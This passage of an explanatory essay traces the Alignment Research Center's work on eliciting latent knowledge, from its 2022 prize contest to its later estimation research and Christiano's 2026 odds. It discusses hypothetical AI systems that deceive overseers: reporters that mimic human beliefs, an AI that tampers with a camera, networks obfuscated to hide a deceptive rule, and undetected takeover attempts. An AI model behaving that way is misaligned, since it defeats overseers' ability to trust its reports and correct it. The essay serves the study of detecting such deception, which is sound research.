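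Another commenter pointed out that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet one could reliably win money by betting that newly finished bridges will stand. Someone replied that this depends on somebody knowing how to sketch a bridge that stays up, and nobody could do this for AI. Christiano would not expect a bridge to survive the worst case, but he felt that if he wrote a program that ended up searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he must have made an avoidable mistake in designing it. A skeptic answered that someone who dies after strapping rockets to an armchair has also made an avoidable mistake.

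The armchair example is ambiguous because one can avoid the fireball by staying on the ground, but Christiano needs a design that flies safely. He and Yudkowsky agreed that nobody had one, but disagreed about whether the feeling that a mistake is avoidable is any evidence that such a design exists. That feeling is weak evidence at best, and Christiano claimed no more than even odds based on it and his other intuitions.

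### What an impossibility argument would have to show

ARC's long list of failed methods may seem to favour the skeptics. A comment on *My research methodology* helps to show why it proves less than it seems to. ARC wants to know whether there is a method *m* such that, for every plausible case *c*, *m* is safe in *c*. The comment describes a standard procedure for problems of this form:

1. Choose a method, and start with an empty list of cases.
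2. Look for a case in which the method fails. If there is none, the method is a solution. Otherwise, add the case to the list.
3. Look for a method that works in every case on the list, and go back to step 2.

The procedure is useful because researchers never have to think about all methods and all cases at once. In step 2 they consider one method across every case, and in step 3 they consider all methods against a short list of cases.

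The search can also end at step 3. If no method works in every case on the list, no method works in every plausible case, and the problem is impossible. But rejecting a hundred proposals shows only that those hundred fail. An impossibility argument has to cover every method within ARC's resource limit, including those nobody has imagined. It must also describe its hard cases well enough to show that the AI knows the truth and still gives an unambiguously wrong answer.

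One writer on the contest tried to reduce the problem to two yes-or-no facts, one observable and one secret. The desired agent answers yes only if the observable fact is true and the secret one is false. A second agent repeats the observable fact, and a third does this about one time in a hundred and is otherwise honest. The writer argued that if the training data do not include the secret fact, no training can reliably produce the desired agent, so the problem as stated is unsolvable. But this argument considers only the training data. ARC's builder may also use the agent's internal computation, so the argument, like the theorems of Friedl and colleagues, leaves out the methods ARC was most interested in.

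A commenter on Christiano's essay described how every competitive scheme that uses AI helpers to build or check safer AI could fail. A helper has to be capable enough to be useful, but also weak or simple enough for people to verify it without other helpers. If no model is both, developers will at some point train a misaligned helper and have no way to catch it. The commenter noted that evolution, on the way from the first mammal to humans, does not seem to have produced a creature that was both. The argument has the right form because it covers a whole class of methods, including ones nobody has tried. Its weakness is the premise that no model is both, since evolution was not selecting for both properties. The commenter anticipated this objection and replied that nobody knows how to make a competitive search for AI models select for both either.

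### When a failure story is good enough

Any claim of impossibility also depends on which cases count as plausible. Shah asked Christiano how he could tell that a failure story was compelling enough to make him look for a new method. Shah's example was iterated amplification, a scheme for training AI assistants. He recalled that around 2016 people were already saying the scheme would struggle to translate between two languages if the people involved knew only one of them. Christiano's later argument against the scheme seemed to Shah to be a clearer and more general form of the same objection, so he asked what had changed.

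Christiano answered that he regards a story about how an algorithm might fail as "basically plausible until proven implausible", which is a pretty low bar. Iterated amplification had perhaps never passed this test, since he could nearly always tell such a story about it. In 2016 he hoped the scheme could do the learning itself, and until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he had decided it needed a more fundamental addition. The main obstacle was that the intermediate results of learning are too large for a model to memorize and too complex to work out again each time it answers a question. His years of applied work had also slowed him down, and he had not yet thought through what a system needed to be safe.

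Christiano's answer separates deciding that a method fails in the worst case from deciding whether to repair or replace it. A low bar for failure makes the first decision quick but doesn't settle the second. He said there was no clean line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm, and in this case the second decision took him years.

Another commenter asked how low ARC's bar is for calling a failure story plausible. If "plausible" covers anything logically and physically possible, ARC's standard amounts to what the commenter called "ordinary paranoia". If it covers much less, the standard is closer to a test of whether a method will work in the typical case. Christiano saw a spectrum and no need for a firm line. He expected that as methods improved, the most plausible remaining failure story would become less plausible until it was obviously not worth worrying about.

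This is reasonable while methods are improving, but it causes trouble if they stop. Someone who finds a far-fetched case that defeats every method may have shown that alignment is impossible in the worst case, or only that the case should not have counted. Christiano's procedure allows for the second conclusion, because when he runs out of ideas he may add an assumption about the world and throw out the cases that violate it.

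One commenter wanted to use this step much more often. He had designed an agent with safety interlocks. In the remaining failure story, the agent's predictive model might wrongly forecast that an action that destroys the interlocks would leave them intact and produce more paperclips. He proposed assuming that the risk of this error is very low, and supporting that assumption with simulations and real experiments. He asked whether Christiano's method allows this. If it does, ARC's standard is much closer to the reviewer's, because a builder could then dismiss a coherent failure story for being unlikely.

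## What the attempt had produced by 2026

ARC had been optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022. At the end of that year it had neither a method that survived the game nor an argument that none could exist. It was working on a new problem, which it hoped would help with the original one.

### The prize contest

In January and February 2022 ARC paid members of the public to play the builder. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal earned at least $5,000 if it handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that the breaker would need a new one. A proposal could earn $50,000 if ARC had not already considered it and it either looked promising enough or required a new idea to break. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No proposal won the $50,000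 prize.

Many contestants arrived at the same ideas, and ARC had already considered most of those ideas. This is some evidence that ARC had not overlooked an easy solution, but the evidence is weak because the contestants had all started from ARC's report. The participant who later reviewed the exercise guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500. One of them, a friend of the reviewer, came to Berkeley to work on ELK and later did research at Anthropic.

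Some contestants proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, hoping that an honest reporter would need only a small change at each step. Christiano described the problem similarly when he answered Soares later that year. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that starts using a second, quite different model of the world alongside the first. An honest reporter needs a complete translation of the new model even while that model has little influence, and switching to simulating a person may be a smaller change than adding that translation.

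Others tried to recognise the human simulator by what it contains. A simulator includes a model of how people think, so it should be easy to adapt into a program that predicts their behaviour. ARC replied with a simulator whose code is so scrambled that nobody can adapt it. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, even the scrambled simulator is simpler than a translator.

After the contest, Mark Xu put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at perhaps one in three. He thought ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not run into anything like a core obstruction.

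### From honest reporters to explanations

ARC had told contestants that better data would probably not be enough, and that the training objective would have to depend on the model's structure as well as its answers. Such an objective requires a way to describe what a network's internal computation does. Late in 2022 ARC published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, about an open problem it called central to its approach to ELK. Mathematicians often have good reason to believe a statement that nobody can prove. They treat quantities as independent unless they know of a connection, make an estimate on that basis, and revise it when someone points out a connection they missed. ARC wanted to formalize this kind of reasoning and apply it to neural networks.

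In the SmartVault, the predictor normally forecasts a diamond on camera because it predicts that the diamond will be on the pedestal. If a plan puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predictor makes the same forecast for a different reason. An owner who had an explanation of the normal forecasts could reject any plan whose forecast the explanation did not cover. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It does not require a reporter that translates the predictor's concepts into human ones, so it avoids the risk of getting a human simulator instead of that reporter.

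ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows an explanation to be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, because an algorithm would use it rather than a person. The post also announces a narrower goal of predicting a network's outputs more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. Its author reported the fastest progress at ARC since first interning there in 2022, and credited most of it to this change.

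### The matching sampling principle

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on *N* random inputs and average the results. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by *N*. ARC conjectures that a "mechanistic" estimate can always do at least as well with about the same computation, provided the algorithm is given a suitable explanation roughly as long as the network's list of parameters. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

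ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but its main rule is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose an algorithm starts with an estimate of zero for the network's average output, then finds that the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Someone sampling would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic algorithm would count those hundred inputs but keep its estimate of zero for all the others until it has a reason to change it.

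ARC gives an example of how an explanation can do better than sampling alone. A developer wants to know how often an AI will do something catastrophic, and has a detector that raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of an alarm is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million. If the conditions are connected, multiplying gives the wrong answer, so the explanation must include every connection that matters.

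An explanation could just state the answer. To prevent this, ARC requires the explanation to give good estimates on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network. In practice, ARC also needs to find the explanation, and it conjectures that this takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. ARC would accept doubling the cost of training, whereas in 2021 it allowed only a small increase.

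ARC first worked on estimating the probability of rare outputs. It then moved to simpler networks with random parameters, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, showed that the principle holds for one class of these networks, wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP is a basic neural network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Their algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer transforms it. It tracks averages, correlations between pairs of units and some higher-order statistics, without running any inputs through the network.

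Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough precision, sampling takes longer than the algorithm by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers networks whose units apply polynomials, but the experiments used a more common kind of unit. With 256 units per layer, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 on networks with four. On networks with eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

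The algorithm did particularly well on rare events. Using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than one in 5,695 with a relative error below 30%. At such probabilities, guessing zero would be better than estimating from that many samples.

These results all concern untrained networks. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees cover only random parameters. ARC has since opened a second contest (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*), with at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

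### Obfuscated networks

ARC still looks for cases that would defeat its own methods. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by ARC researcher Mike Winer, describes one that threatens any analysis of a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which one a scrambled version came from. A network scrambled this way could hide a rule for deceiving people that no practical study of its parameters would find.

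This is the contest's scrambled simulator applied to the whole network. ARC's reply is to record each new piece of structure as training adds it. The record would supply the explanation that the estimator needs. This is a fair answer under the rules of the game, because the developer runs the training and can observe all of it.

Nobody has shown that training produces networks scrambled like this, so an experimenter might have ignored the case. The case affected ARC's plans because ARC wanted a method that would work even on such networks. But ARC does not yet know how to turn a record of training into an explanation. Winer says ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

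### Matolcsi's criticism

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical that its plan would work. He then wrote a series of posts about the obstacles, and ARC announced the series on its site. He thought ARC might still discover a useful empirical technique along the way, but he did not expect a principled solution.

His greatest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside a network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the words occur together in its training data, and an explanation of the network has to include this as a brute fact. But if some facts can go unexplained, "the model behaves well when asked to" might be one of them, and a deceptive model could go undetected.

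The opposite mistake is to explain too much. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. An algorithm rewarded for deeper explanations might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never explain why the model behaves well. Matolcsi saw no good plan for directing the effort to what mattered.

He also pointed out that people often explain events by someone's goals. For example, they expect a shop to have food because the staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. The explanation that a competent AI wants the SmartVault's camera to show a diamond fits an AI that guards the diamond and one that tampers with the camera equally well.

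Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its position. It now aimed to explain everything in a purely computational system, and would accept brute facts only about data from the outside world. In chess, for example, ARC had once been willing to treat the value of a queen as a brute fact. Now it wanted to calculate how much losing the queen lowers a program's chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than it could by playing out games with the same amount of computation.

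He also thought ARC no longer had to decide which behaviour to explain. One explanation about as large as the network would cover all the structure it had learned, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by using more computation. ARC would also look for the simplest facts about the outside world that account for the model's performance, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not turn it up.

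This answers the worry about where to draw the line by making the task much harder. If ARC fails to explain a chess program, it can no longer say that the missing part was a brute fact. Christiano acknowledged that the change made the plan look much more ambitious. His answer about real-world data is less developed, and ARC could test it only after learning to explain networks in well-defined settings such as games.

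### What ARC cannot yet explain

ARC is a long way from that. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest it has studied closely has 432 and picks out the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy.

ARC understands part of how this network works. One of its 16 hidden units roughly tracks the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest. Others together compute the largest number with one input left out, which helps identify the second largest. But most of the remaining units are densely connected, and the small errors in ARC's account add up. ARC could not turn its partial understanding into an estimate of the network's accuracy that competed with sampling, and says doing so would be a major breakthrough. A chatbot can easily do the same task, so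 anyone who hopes to explain chatbots fully should be able to explain this network first.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the plan closest to the original question about the diamond, is in a worse state because nobody has stated exactly what it should achieve. Winer says that no one has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, that he can't begin to articulate how it would work, and that it is mostly on hold.

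The other part of the plan, estimating the probability of a catastrophe and training the model to lower it, raises the same question. In the comments on *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano says that an estimator would never report that a model is trying to take over. It could instead estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated, and that estimate would jump when a takeover began, unless investigators would not notice the takeover. This exception is the problem of the tampered camera again. Christiano has some ideas for defining the diamond as the cause of what people normally observe, but says they are far from complete.

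ELK might still turn out to be easy in practice, as some optimists hoped in 2021. One commenter on *Returning to ARC* reports a small experiment that counts against the simplest version of this hope. The commenter used a proof checker to establish which equations imply which others, then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to recover the answers. The probe did well on questions in the format it was trained on, but fell almost to chance when similar statements were put in a different template. So a probe can appear to detect what a model knows when it has only learned something about one way of asking. A single small test cannot show that better probes would fail. The experiment also did not test ARC's central case, because the proof checker supplied correct answers throughout and there were no human mistakes for the probe to imitate.

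### Christiano's bet

Christiano announced in August 2026 that he had returned to ARC as executive director. *Returning to ARC* gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody could get competitive work out of such systems without the systems taking over. He thinks other researchers could then probably gain months or years, not decades, and that people would spend much of that time dealing with immediate threats. He considers ARC's plan the most promising single backup and wants to do as much of the thinking as possible beforehand.

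Christiano puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. In 2021 he gave 25–50% for finding the methods he was then looking for, but that estimate had no deadline. The new figure depends on two claims. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he puts the chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon below 50%. Even if the first claim were certain and the second had a 50% chance, ARC would need a 20% chance of meeting its remaining requirements, such as handling real-world data and finishing in time, to reach 10% overall.

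Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. That is a fall of 0.4 percentage points, or 2% of the risk. If one ignores the smaller benefits he also counts, the 2% is the amount by which ARC's work raises the chance of success, multiplied by the share of the risk that success would remove:

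- If the whole 10% chance depends on ARC's work, success has to remove a fifth of the risk.
- If half of it does, because others might succeed without ARC, success has to remove two-fifths.

Christiano says that success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that ARC's work makes success significantly more likely, but he gives no figure for either. The 20–30% matters indirectly, because a backup is worth most if existing methods fail. He thinks a takeover could also happen because developers use workable methods badly, and a backup may remove less of the risk if much of it comes from this.

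The result is most sensitive to the 10% chance that the plan works. Matolcsi recalled that people at ARC usually gave their plan a 10–20% chance of working, and his own estimate was much lower. If the chance were 1% and everything else stayed the same, the risk would fall only from 20% to 19.96%.

Even a 2% reduction in risk would be a lot for an organisation whose staff page lists five full-time researchers. Christiano argues that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some would succeed and the total risk would fall greatly. Fifty such projects, each removing 2% of the remaining risk, would reduce a 20% risk to about 7%.

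Christiano also writes in *Returning to ARC* that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will know within 6–12 months, or between February and August 2027. The test, which ARC did not have in 2022, is whether its methods can explain trained networks in settings where no brute facts are allowed. Christiano is prepared to give up on any method that does not scale as well as training does. He does not say which networks ARC must have explained by August 2027, so if it has made only partial progress by then, he will have to judge whether to continue.
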